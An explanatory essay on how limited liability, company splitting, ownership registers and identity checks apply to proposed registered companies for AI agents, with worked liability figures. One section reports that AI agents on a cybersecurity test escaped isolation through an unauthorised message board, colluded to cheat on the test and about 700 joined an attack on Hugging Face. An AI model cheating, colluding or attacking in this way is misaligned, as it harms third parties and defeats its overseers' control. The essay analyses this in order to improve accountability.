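In LoPucki's 2018 figures, the cheapest company cost $70 to form and the fastest took an hour, while an instance of an AI agent starts in seconds. Arbel and colleagues write that starting an instance is millions of times easier than forming a company, which would put its cost below a hundredth of a cent. They give no measurement to support that multiple, but it is plausible for a short request to a small model.

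Keeping a company costs more than forming one, since most have to file papers and pay fees every year. Before lending to a new company, a bank checks the state registry and contacts the managers, and it may ask for notarised documents or a meeting. Arbel and colleagues estimate that this takes days of back-and-forth. An instance of an AI agent needs computing power while it runs, but costs almost nothing once it stops.

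Starting another instance of an agent doesn't limit anyone's liability. If Greta Holm's agent starts fifty copies, they all act for Harbour Vans, which is liable for any debts they run up. But copying does get around limits set per agent. If a tyre dealer gives every registered agent £10,000 of credit, fifty copies can run up £500,000. The dealer can prevent this by setting one limit for the customer, but that won't work if the agent can set up a separate company for each copy.

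The A-corp's instant credential checks would make this easier, because banks' slow checks are part of what makes a new company inconvenient to use today.

### Twenty companies instead of one

Suppose Holm's delivery business has grown and now owns £1,000,000 of vans and other property. Each year it has a 2 per cent chance of causing £500,000 of harm. A single company could pay in full, so its expected cost is £10,000 a year.

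Holm now splits the business into 20 equal companies with £50,000 each. Only the company whose van caused the accident owes anything, so the victim collects £50,000. The expected cost falls by £9,000, to £1,000 a year.

She has to maintain 19 extra companies to get that saving. If each costs £300 a year (an assumed figure), the total is £5,700 and splitting is worthwhile, but at £500 each the total is £9,500, which is more than she saves.

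But Holm need not choose 20. With *n* companies, where *n* is at least two, and a yearly cost of *c* for each extra one, her expected payment plus running costs is

£20,000/*n* + (*n* − 1) × *c*

The £20,000 is 2 per cent of her total assets. Choosing the *n* that makes the sum smallest gives the following results.

| Yearly cost of each extra company | Best number of companies | Victim collects | Holm's expected yearly cost |
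|---|---|---|---|
| £1,700 | 1 | £500,000 | £10,000 |
| £500 | 6 | £166,667 | £5,833 |
| £300 | 8 | £125,000 | £4,600 |
| £5 | 63 | £15,873 | £627 |

A charge of £500 therefore stops the twenty-way split but leaves a six-way split that saves Holm more than £4,000 a year. The charge would have to exceed about £1,667 to make every equal split unprofitable. If software could form and run a company for £5 a year, the victim would collect about as much as Harbour Vans had in the bank when it hit the cyclist.

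The calculation assumes that courts treat the companies as separate, that customers don't mind the separation, and that the property is easy to divide, which is true of vans but wouldn't be true of a chemical plant.

An unequal split is worse for the victim and needs only one extra company. Holm could leave £15,000 in the company that drives the vans and put the other £985,000, including the vans, in a second company that leases them out. Unless the law makes the leasing company pay for accidents, her expected payment is £300 a year. The £500 charge for the second company brings her cost to £800, far below the £5,833 of the six-way split. The yearly charge would deter this only if it exceeded £9,700, which is nearly as much as the expected harm. Charging for each company can discourage a fleet owner from forming dozens of them, but it does little to stop owners from separating property from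 risk, as LoPucki described in the 1990s.

### Capital, insurance and shared liability

A minimum capital rule limits how thinly Holm can spread her money. If every company must hold £100,000, she can form no more than ten. When companies cost £5 each, this raises what the victim collects from £15,873 to £100,000. When they cost £300 each, the rule changes nothing, because she would already choose to form eight companies with £125,000 each.

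A minimum of £500,000 would remove the saving from either kind of split. It would also shut out an honest owner with one van and £20,000 in savings, so a legislature would probably choose a lower figure and leave part of the problem in place.

Compulsory insurance places a smaller burden on that owner. A business one-twentieth the size of Holm's has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the £500,000 harm, so full cover would cost £500 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit:

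0.1% × £500,000 = £500

Twenty such policies cost £10,000, the same as the undivided business would expect to pay, so splitting it saves nothing, however cheap companies become. But the cover has to be large enough to pay for the harm, and the compulsory insurance on William Carlton's taxis was not. An insurer would also need some record of how often agents cause harm before it could price the risk.

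Shared liability doesn't require anyone to predict the size of the harm. If all 20 companies answer for one another's accidents, the victim collects the full £500,000 and Holm has spent £5,700 on paperwork for nothing. But the victim has to find the other companies and persuade a court to treat them as one business. If that succeeds only half the time, the expected payment under the twenty-way split is

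2% × (½ × £500,000 + ½ × £50,000) = £5,500

Holm then saves £4,500. That no longer covers the £5,700 cost of 19 companies at £300 each, but it easily covers the £95 cost at £5 each. As companies get cheaper, courts have to connect them more reliably to have the same effect. Shared liability also fails if Holm has already taken the profits out of all 20.

### Why AT&T has not split itself up

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues grant that AI systems might form a new A-corp for every instance, but they expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage it. They argue that it would also get in the way of the A-corp's own work, and point out that AT&T hasn't formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

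AT&T is a poor test because a telephone company rarely does a single customer £500,000 of harm, so a separate subsidiary for each customer would cost far more than it saved. Taxis carry a serious risk of injury on every trip, and Carlton and the owners in *Teller* did split their fleets among several companies. If Carlton's companies shared a garage and repairs, as Walkovszky alleged, the split hardly affected the daily work.

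Splitting might be even less trouble for agents. The A-corp design lets a manager give limited permissions to other A-corps as well as to its own sub-agents, so twenty A-corps could share work through the same system of keys and tokens that one would use internally. Capital is an obstacle only if the law sets a minimum, and the proposal doesn't set one. Holm could divide £1,000,000 among twenty accounts and still have the full amount.

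Reputation is a better reason to expect restraint. Arbel and colleagues think long-lived A-corps will build track records. A hospital buying courier services may well prefer a company with ten years of deliveries and a healthy balance to a new one. But most of the saving in Holm's example came at the expense of someone like the cyclist, who never chose the company.

### One agent with twenty keys

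The argument that A-corps will sort agents by their goals also has a gap. Arbel and colleagues explain why an agent would refuse to share its master key with another agent whose goals differ, but not why an agent would hold only one key. Twenty honestly registered A-corps could all be run by one manager, or by twenty copies of a manager with the same goals.

A manager that spreads its assets over several A-corps is in the same position as Anna and Betty, the twins in the example, when each is content as long as one of them succeeds. If a court takes all of one A-corp's assets, the others can keep operating.

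Splitting capital across many A-corps can greatly weaken deterrence. The agent that could earn £10,000 through a shortcut likely to cause £400,000 of damage has an even chance of having to pay. If it runs one A-corp with £1,000,000, its expected loss is £200,000. If it runs 63 with £15,873 each and uses only one for the shortcut, its expected loss is about £7,900, less than the £10,000 it would earn.

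Arbel and colleagues mention in passing a real case in which a Brazilian court ordered identical twins to both pay child support, because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father and neither would admit it. The court was able to help the child without settling which twin was responsible. A judge could similarly make a group of A-corps pay together when they cover for one another. But a twin who wanted to tell the truth and didn't know it would have paid for his brother's conduct. An A-corp that merely runs on the same model as a fraudulent one could suffer the same injustice, because sharing a model is much weaker evidence of a common purpose than sharing a bank account.

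### Model, deployment, instance or principal

Registering agents directly wouldn't avoid the problem, because somebody must still decide what to register. *AI Identity* (2026) separates four things an agent's identity might refer to: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. A register based on these would list, respectively, models, deployments (models with particular instructions and tools), instances or principals.

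| Unit | What copying an agent does to the register | How to get a fresh entry | What the entry is best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing | Train the model a little further | Recalling a faulty model |
| Deployment | Nothing, if the setup stays the same | Change the instructions | Stopping every agent with that setup |
| Instance | Adds an entry | Start another instance | Finding which copy acted |
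| Principal | Nothing | Form a company or hire a nominee | Deciding who should pay |

A register of models would be short and fairly stable, but millions of unrelated users may run the same model. The register would also depend on knowing which model is running. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, but *AI Identity* points out that a card offers no cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one it describes. When a model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of examples, Chan and colleagues would give the resulting system a new identifier that links to the original, so a user couldn't shed a bad record by retraining.

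Deployments are easier to change. One way to identify a deployment is to compute a hash of its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma. This is useful for detecting tampering, but it is a bad way to track someone who wants to avoid being tracked, because they can get a new code by making a trivial edit.

Most technical proposals would count instances. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares instance IDs to the numbers that an operating system gives to running programs, which let an administrator stop one program without turning off the computer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for IDs specific enough to distinguish the actions of otherwise identical agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give a new ID to every copy, even one that lasts only seconds, and link each sub-agent to its parent.

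A limit on each instance fails as soon as the agent copies itself, so the links between instances matter as much as the number of instances. Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system must handle agents that people clone, merge or fork into different versions. The system should record the agents' genealogy and permissions, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Chan and colleagues say that if a user of a company's agents saves an instance and reloads it later, the instance should normally keep its ID, because its past incidents still help to predict its behaviour. If a user combines several instances into a new one, they say the new instance should get its own ID, with links to the parts.

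These links are easy to avoid. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, and the deployer will see a new instance with no ancestor. A user can also combine two of the deployer's instances with software run at home, and the deployer may never learn about it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could compare the inputs to a user's different instances, but they consider this invasive and perhaps justified only when the stakes are high.

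Limits on delegated authority don't solve the counting problem either. If fifty sub-agents each have a £10,000 limit, they can each place a £9,000 order and spend £450,000 in total, unless they share a single budget.

Of the four, only the principal is both unaffected by copying and able to owe money. Its weakness is that a principal can be a company, and companies can multiply too. The link between an agent and its principal can also become outdated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some agents will outlive the session in which a user authorised them, and asks organisations to decide whether the agent's credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval. An agent that Holm started in March and forgot should not still be spending in her company's name in October just because nobody set an end date.

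A workable register would probably record both the instance and the principal, and apply its limits to the principal. An investigator needs to know which copy acted, and a dealer extending credit needs to know how much all the copies have already borrowed in total.

### About 700 agents and one operator

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what each kind of record could contribute. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them, each running in an isolated environment, found one another through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, writes that the agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test. The attack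 grew out of this, and about 700 agents took part.

Hugging Face would have benefited most from a record of the principal. That record would have led it to OpenAI whether it had noticed one agent or 700, and OpenAI could both stop the agents and pay for damage.

Tracing the agents through their models would have been a less direct way to find who was running them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several models took part, so a register of models would have returned several entries. All of them would have led to OpenAI, because the developer was also running the agents. If a customer had been running a widely available model, the entry would have identified only the developer.

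If the agents shared a setup, a record of the deployment could have helped OpenAI stop them all at once. But that record would have been too broad for assigning blame, since most of the agents on the test never used the message board.

Only records of individual instances could separate those that attacked from those that only exchanged messages or did neither, and this proved hard to do. People first believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The outside investigators spent six days reconstructing what had happened. Reliable instance IDs might have shortened that work, and with a more accurate early count, OpenAI would have known that it was dealing with large-scale coordination.

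But a family tree of instances wouldn't have shown who was working with whom, because the agents met on a message board. Axios reports that the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a fresh successor when its computing budget ran low, and the successor then assigned jobs to the others. If the successor was already running, a record of which agent started which would have missed that handover. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logging messages and handovers between agents as well as their identities, and in this case those logs would have been more useful than a record of ancestry.

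An intruder won't volunteer an ID, so the records would have to come from the machines it runs on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns part of this job to cloud platforms, which would tie an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in so that a thief couldn't use them elsewhere. A platform would also have to keep its own record of each agent's outgoing connections to catch one that presented no credentials.

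The case is easy for any registration system, because one well-known company ran every agent, kept transcripts and published a report. It would have been much harder if someone had formed 700 companies and given each a single agent.

### Adding up everything under common control

A rule for that harder case would add up all the companies and agents that one person controls, then apply its limits to the total. The 50 Percent Rule already does something similar for companies that sanctioned people own. For agents, the total could determine how much insurance the person must carry, how much the agents may spend, and which assets an accident victim can claim.

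Holm would then gain nothing from forming more companies. The rule would require £500,000 of cover for the whole business, at an expected cost of £10,000 a year, whether she had one company, 20 or 63. She also wouldn't pay more if her agent started a hundred harmless copies to read tenders. A fee for each instance would make those copies more expensive, which is a good reason not to charge one.

Ownership alone would be too narrow a test, because someone can direct an A-corp without holding shares in it, by keeping a copy of the master key, paying for its computing power or writing its instructions. Investigators could look for A-corps that share a key, a payment account or a common ancestor among their managing agents. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, two unrelated businesses may have agents with a common ancestor only because they bought the same ready-made agent from the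 same supplier.

Adding everything together would also burden honest groups. Hansmann and Kraakman's linen supplier could judge a hotel company without studying its owner's oil fields. If every company under common control had to pay the others' debts, the supplier would have to consider the oil business again. A narrower rule could avoid most of this by sharing liability only for harm to people who never chose to deal with the company, such as accident victims, and not for contract debts. It could also begin with companies in the same line of business, which would cover ten taxi companies but not the hotels.

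Holm could still try to divide control by finding other people to act as principals. This is slower than copying an agent because she needs a human for each one, and any of them might talk. It is still practical, though, because one person can serve many companies, as the busiest nominee directors do. A rule that counted all companies under the same nominee together, unless the nominee could show that they had different owners, would make each nominee much less useful.

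Common control is the wrong test when agents combine without their users' knowledge. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 customers of one AI company, a count by customer would have found one agent each, and the customers might not have known that their agents had joined an attack. Holding them liable for one another's agents would be hard to defend, since none of them could have seen or closed the message board. The AI company would have been in a much better position to notice that hundreds of its instances were exchanging files, so a liability rule for such attacks would do better to start with the company.

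## Whether registered information is true, and who checks it

Adding up everything one person controls works only if the records name that person correctly, and company registers have often taken names on trust. For years Companies House, the British registry, published whatever people typed into its forms. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Those entries probably did little harm, since nobody would believe them. Plausible false names are far more useful to criminals, and nobody can count them just by reading the register.

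### Emails from invented consultants

For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed firms around the world that form and sell companies, to test whether the firms would check who they were. Under FATF's rules, these formation agents should identify each customer, normally by asking for a copy of the customer's passport.

Many countries don't regulate formation agents, so the researchers had no list to work from. They found 3,773 agents by searching Google for phrases such as "company formation". They then invented 21 consultants, each with a common male name from his supposed home country. Each consultant said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he had to send. If a firm replied but ignored the question about documents,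 he asked again. The researchers planned to approach each firm twice, at least three months apart to avoid suspicion.

The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of photo identification, and partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy. In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, they approached firms 7,146 times. Firms ignored 4,365 of these approaches and turned down 747. In 1,418 cases firms asked for some form of identification, and in the other 616 they offered a company without asking for any.

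About 22 per cent of the replies contained no request for identification. Life & Letters (2014), a University of Texas magazine, reported that almost half of the firms that replied failed to ask for "proper" identification, but that figure also includes firms that would have accepted an uncertified copy.

The researchers were surprised to find that firms in tax havens followed the identification rules more often than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the founders of FATF, which wrote the rules. They measured this with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers to sell a company without identification. If 5 per cent of approaches succeed, the count is 20. The count was more than 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and only about 10 in the OECD.

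American firms rarely answered, probably because many deal only with domestic customers. In 274 of the 660 replies from the United States, the firm offered a company without requiring identification, and in only 62 did it ask for any. Firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were especially lax.

The researchers also randomly varied the emails to see whether firms were more careful with riskier customers. For comparison, some came from an apparently low-risk customer. Others changed his nationality or added a few sentences that hinted at terrorism or corruption, mentioned the US tax authority, or offered to pay extra. According to AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), firms made fewer anonymous offers when the email raised terrorism or tax, but fewer of them asked for proper documents too. Offers of extra money also made firms less likely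 to comply. It seems that some firms avoided an alarming customer, but those that stayed in touch didn't check him more carefully, as FATF's system relies on them to do.

A second round in 2020 and 2021 involved about 5,400 approaches. The results are preliminary, and the columns don't add up to exactly 100 per cent.

| Response to an approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
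| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company with no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

The second search for firms was more thorough, and some of the original firms had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers, so the comparison does not show that firms got worse. Findley and colleagues fairly say only that it is hard to see any improvement. They also admit that the experiment recorded only what formation agents asked for, so it could not detect the main reform of the decade, the public ownership register.

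### Laws that countries have but do not apply

FATF's inspectors have found a similar gap. Across the 120 countries they had assessed by 2022, an average of 52 per cent had the necessary laws on companies and trusts, but only the 9 per cent already mentioned were preventing misuse effectively. In the 59 assessment reports that FATF examined closely, every country that did well collected ownership information from several sources, as the standard now requires, but 84 per cent of the countries that used several sources scored low or moderate. About two-thirds allowed nominees, and only about a third had adequate safeguards for them. Many countries had penalties for false or missing information but seldom imposed them.

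These scores are several years old. FATF has since begun a new round of evaluations that, according to FATF (2026), places more weight on results. Italy was among the first countries evaluated. ACAMS's *Beneficial ownership gaps mar Italy's otherwise solid FATF scorecard* reports that Italy did well in eight areas but was only "moderate" on corporate transparency.

Findley and colleagues compared the laws that various countries and territories had in 2010 with how their formation agents behaved in the first experiment. Agents tended to behave better where the laws were stricter, but differences in the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. Findley and colleagues call this relationship relatively strong, but it looks modest for a rule that tells firms fairly precisely what to ask for. The relationship also doesn't show that the laws caused the behaviour, because offshore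 centres were under heavy foreign pressure at the time, which could have produced both the laws and the careful firms.

### A year of identity checks in Britain

Britain now requires directors and people with significant control to prove who they are, to try to correct the weakness that let the name Mr Jesus Christ onto the register. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) gives the registry's figures for the first year. By 11 November 2026, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements, and the checks covered 12.18 million appointments, about 83 per cent of those on the register. An appointment is a role rather than a person, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026), so someone with ten directorships is counted ten times.

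Many people waited for the deadline to verify their identity. At the end of June, only 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of people with significant control had told the registry they had done so, according to *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026).

The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Companies House says that better detection has also stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form companies. But the register already contained a lot of false information. National Law Review's *Cleaning House* reports that officials have removed 151,000 misused company addresses, along with 119,000 addresses of officers and 95,200 of people with significant control. The High Court also shut down five companies that had no genuine business but had filed false accounts, some of them forged, claiming turnover of up to £642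 million.

These numbers set a minimum for how much of the register was false, because they count only what officials found. Estimating the error rate would require investigating a random sample of entries.

Realtid's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* ("Donald Duck on the Board", 2026) describes how Shareflo, a software company, looked for fake directors indirectly, by counting companies with overdue filings. A British company can't file its annual confirmation statement unless its directors have verified their identity, so a company with a fake director should be late. On 1 September 2026, Shareflo found 56,710 private companies whose statements were between one and twelve months overdue, 139 per cent more than a year earlier. Under 39,000 were still late on 19 September. Excluding companies whose directors had verified themselves elsewhere left 33,675, or about 1 per cent of the three million active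 private companies Shareflo had examined.

Shareflo thinks some of these directors can't verify themselves because they are not who they claim to be. That is plausible, but a late filing doesn't prove it. Forgetful and disorganised people also miss deadlines for new requirements, and most of the companies were very small. The true figure could also be higher than 1 per cent, since a fake director with a good forged passport would have filed on time.

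We can learn little about fake directors from the first UK prosecutions for failing to verify identity. In September 2026 a London court convicted three people and fined them between £80 and £307. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) reports that two had carried on as directors without verifying their identity, though both had verified it by the time of the hearing. The third had verified his own identity but had let one of the others carry on as a director unverified. All three were real people, and the cases were about a missed deadline. A director who doesn't exist is much harder to summon, and a £300 fine wouldn't worry anybody who was using a company to launder money.

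The new checks do not yet apply to a company that owns or directs another company, according to Mondaq's *Understanding ECCTA*, so if Kestrel were the registered controller of Harbour Vans, the check would not extend to the people behind Kestrel. The same article notes that an unverified director's acts are still valid. Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* (2026) reports that people who file documents on a company's behalf won't need to verify their identity until November 2027 at the earliest.

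Unauthorised people can also change correct information. Rowe's *Companies House security issue comment* describes a flaw in the registry's online filing service that let a logged-in user alter some of another company's details. Companies House introduced the flaw by accident in an October 2025 update, a month before the identity checks began.

### Whether registers reduce crime

Companies House forecasts that verifying everyone on the register would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year in corporate transparency. Its other figures are counts of checks, corrections and fines, so they can't show whether crime has fallen, honest firms have invested more, or fewer criminals have bought houses in London.

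Global Shell Games doesn't settle this either. It assigned emails to formation agents at random, so it shows how a hint of terrorism affected their replies. But it didn't assign registers to countries at random, and it measured the supply of anonymous companies, not what buyers did with them.

A register's effect on crime is hard to measure, because a launderer who gives up on British companies may buy Irish ones, and a good register could increase the number of crimes the police know about. A convincing study would need similar companies that became subject to a rule at different times. Britain might have such companies, because existing directors had to verify their identity when their company's next annual statement fell due, and those dates are spread over the year. A researcher could compare companies that reached the deadline in January with similar ones that reached it in October.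 A gap of a few months would be long enough to detect a rush to close companies, but probably not a change in money laundering.

### Why banks and formation agents do the checking

A registry official usually sees only a form, so gatekeepers such as banks do much of the checking. A bank deals with its customer over time and can see where the money goes. If Paul Reed is registered as the owner of Kestrel but every dividend he receives goes to Greta Holm the next morning, the bank is well placed to notice. It can also refuse the account, which is a heavier penalty than a £300 fine.

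Gatekeepers have a weak incentive to check carefully because the people they check pay them. A formation agent earns nothing from a customer it turns away, and if a company it sets up turns out to belong to a drug trafficker, somebody else usually bears the loss. Supervision could strengthen that incentive, but FATF found that supervisors of non-financial businesses, such as formation agents and lawyers, largely concentrated on the riskiest ones in only 3 per cent of countries. For banks and other financial firms, the figure was 17 per cent.

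Banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks in 72 per cent of the countries FATF reviewed, while formation agents did so in only 6 per cent. Britain lets authorised agents such as accountants carry out its new identity checks, so the register's accuracy depends partly on a kind of business that has performed badly elsewhere.

Even the better checks can be poor. David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate", because staff collected the right forms without thinking about the risk. This was an exaggeration by FATF's own figures, but Findley and colleagues note that every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, has been involved in a money laundering or related scandal.

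A check made when an account opens can also go out of date. Biometric Update's *Business identity checks face limits* discusses A7, a Moscow-backed payments network accused of using front companies and false invoices to get around sanctions. The article quotes companies that recommend continuous monitoring, which they sell, but the recommendation is reasonable because an owner can pass an honest check in March and sell the company to a sanctioned buyer in June.

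### Gatekeepers for agents

An AI agent also depends on businesses that could check who is behind it.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Model host (a deployer that runs the model) | Which customer started an instance, and what the instance did | Run a published model without a host |
| Cloud provider | Who rents the machines, and their outgoing connections | Use private or stolen computers |
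| Payment firm | Who sends and receives money | Pay in cryptocurrency |
| Platform, such as a marketplace or telephone network | Orders, listings, calls and messages | Have the agent pose as a human |

The experience with formation agents suggests that the average gatekeeper matters less than the worst one. In the second round of emails, about one approach in ten produced an offer without identification. If each approach has the same independent chance, a customer who writes to 30 firms will get at least one such offer with a probability of

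1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

This takes a person a few days of tedious correspondence. An AI agent could write to all 30 in a minute and to every formation agent on the researchers' list in an afternoon. It could look for a careless model host or payment firm in the same way.

Checks should therefore work best where an agent can't choose who checks it. A thief who wants money from a particular account has to get past that account's bank, even if other banks are less strict. Large cloud providers are another good place to check, because there are few of them and a very large group of agents needs a lot of computing power, though a small group could still run almost anywhere.

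### A duty on both sides of a transaction

Some checking might happen without any law. For example, a tyre dealer who gives an agent 30 days to pay has good reason to ask who will pay. But Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary checking won't be enough.

Pedestrians and other strangers never get the chance to ask an agent who it is, and agents may lie about their identity. Sometimes neither side wants to know who the other is. Arbel and colleagues cite Silk Road, an online marketplace for illegal goods that attracted both buyers and sellers because it was anonymous. The most common problem may be respectable businesses that prefer not to check, because checking costs money and drives away customers, and a seller who never asked can say he didn't know.

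The emails from invented consultants are good evidence for that last reason. Most of the firms that asked for no identification were probably not criminals and just wanted to make a sale.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore require any agent that takes economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp and present its credentials. Any business or platform dealing with the agent would have to verify them, and a business that failed to do so could become jointly liable for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented a fraudulent credential could face civil or criminal penalties. A lighter version would apply only in areas such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving.

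Joint liability is the most useful part of this. It would give gatekeepers a reason to check, and it would often give the victim a defendant with money, so it would matter less if an A-corp had only £15,000 in the bank. If a cloud provider rented machines to an agent without credentials and the agent then broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could sue the provider.

Checking an AI agent's credential should also be easier than checking a person's passport, since software can do it in milliseconds, so businesses would have one less excuse for not checking. They might still skip the check to make a sale. A legal duty may not prevent this, since formation agents in many countries already had one when the researchers wrote to them. A regulator would have to test whether businesses were complying. It could use the researchers' method and send out AI agents with missing or expired credentials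 to see which businesses served them.

Heavy penalties might also make gatekeepers refuse customers instead of checking them. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent between the two rounds of emails, while requests for certified identification fell. The two groups of firms differed, so this doesn't prove a trend, but refusing anyone unusual is an easy way to avoid penalties. This would hurt honest small businesses with unfamiliar agents.

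The duty on counterparties is also limited because Arbel and colleagues would not ask people buying for themselves for any new identification. If an agent convincingly poses as a person, the dealer won't know to ask for the credential the agent is required to show.

### Front persons, forgeries and agents without a host

Suppose Holm pays Paul Reed £500 to register an A-corp in his own name. Reed shows his real passport, receives the master key and emails it to Holm. Every later check will succeed, even though Holm's name will not appear anywhere. The dealer will learn that the A-corp exists, and a court will learn that Reed owns it.

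Swedes call people like Reed *målvakter*, or goalkeepers, and Realtid has reported that the same known front persons appear repeatedly in companies that go bankrupt. In one Swedish case the front person was a dead man. Stricter identity checks would have caught that, but they don't help when a living person agrees to be named. Better clues are that one person owns an improbable number of companies, which a registry could notice, or that the money always goes to somebody else, which a bank could notice.

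If a registry accepts a forged passport, it issues a genuine credential in the name of a person who doesn't exist, and thousands of businesses then rely on that credential without looking at the passport. The speed that makes the A-corp attractive also spreads one mistake widely. Richard Thornton, Shareflo's founder, supports Britain's checks but warns that forging identity documents is getting easier. A registry would need to recheck owners periodically and cancel every credential based on a false identity.

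Published models also weaken the scheme. A developer could train a model to present its credentials without being asked, but Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that not every developer would do this and that users can undo the training. They point out that somebody removed most of the safeguards from a model OpenAI had published. If Holm runs such a model on her own computer, only the businesses it deals with, such as a bank or a marketplace, can check it.

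Cryptocurrency can remove the bank from that list. An agent can create its own cryptocurrency wallet in a moment, without a passport or a company, and exchange money directly with anyone else who has a wallet. It becomes easier to trace when it buys from a seller who accepts only ordinary money, because it then needs an exchange or a human helper, and governments can make exchanges identify their customers. But if the agent needs only computing power, and one provider accepts cryptocurrency without asking who the customer is, it can earn, spend and keep running without any gatekeeper checking its identity.

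### What a valid credential proves

When the dealer's software checks a signed order for tyres against the A-corp's public key, the check fails if anyone has changed the order since the agent signed it, for example from £900 to £9,000. It also fails if somebody signed with a different key.

A successful test therefore shows that the signer had the matching secret key and that the order hasn't changed since it was signed. The registry adds the identity of the A-corp and the limits on the agent's authority.

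None of this shows who is giving the holder orders. The signature would be the same if a dishonest email had tricked the agent, a thief had copied the key, or Reed had sent the key to Holm.

Bitcoin, whose users also authorise payments with digital signatures, shows this limit clearly. Anyone can verify that the owner of a particular key approved a payment, but often nobody knows who the owner is. An A-corp's signature is more informative only because a registry has attached a name to the key. Cryptography secures the link between the key and the order, but linking the key to a person still depends on an official or an accountant checking a passport, and on the passport holder telling the truth about whom he works for.

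Arbel and colleagues accept part of this and try to make it harmless by treating every properly signed act as the A-corp's own. The rule is sensible for the dealer, who couldn't have known that a manager had been careless with its key, and it gives the A-corp a reason to protect the key. Banks and shops already use similar rules to divide losses from stolen cards.

But the rule decides which company pays, so it doesn't help the cyclist if that company is Reed's and has no money. To make Holm pay, he would need evidence that no signature contains, such as the email in which Reed sent her the key or the bank records showing where the profits went.

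## Whether governments will keep such rules and agree on them

Checks on owners and agents work only while governments keep requiring them. The United States set up a national ownership register, collected roughly 15 million records, and then exempted almost every company that had been required to report. The Treasury now plans to delete the records of American companies and owners.

A register of AI agents could meet the same resistance, since millions of honest users would have to register so that investigators could find a few dishonest ones. A country that kept its register would still have to deal with agents from places that never had one.

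### The lawsuits against the Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) became law on 1 January 2021 with support from both parties, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now Trump's secretary of state, was one of its champions, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. Reporting began on 1 January 2024.

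Small businesses challenged the Act in court. The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and the challengers argued that merely existing as a company under state law isn't trade. They also argued that requiring companies to report to a law enforcement database violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. A federal court in Alabama held the Act unconstitutional in 2024, but its order protected only the parties to that case.

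A Texas court caused the bigger disruption on 3 December 2024, when it suspended the Act nationwide four weeks before existing companies had to file. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting*, an appeals court restored the Act on 23 December, and a different panel of the same court suspended it again on 26 December. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order on 23 January 2025, but a second Texas order kept the deadline on hold until 18 February.

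In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act, reversing the Alabama decision on both grounds, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The court rejected only the claim that the Act is invalid on its face, so a company could still object to how the Act applies to it. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court has since declined to hear two challenges. By then the Treasury had already exempted U.S. companies from reporting their owners, which was what most of the Act's opponents wanted.

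### Why the Treasury exempted American companies

The Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against US citizens and companies on 2 March 2025. Later that month, its bureau FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States, and a final rule took effect on 14 August 2026. FinCEN used a power Congress had given the Treasury to exempt further kinds of company if it found that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" against crime.

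FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) gives the burden on small businesses as the main reason. FinCEN had estimated that first reports and updates would take $22.7 billion worth of labour in the first year. It had expected the original rule to cover about 32.6 million companies, so the average cost was about $700:

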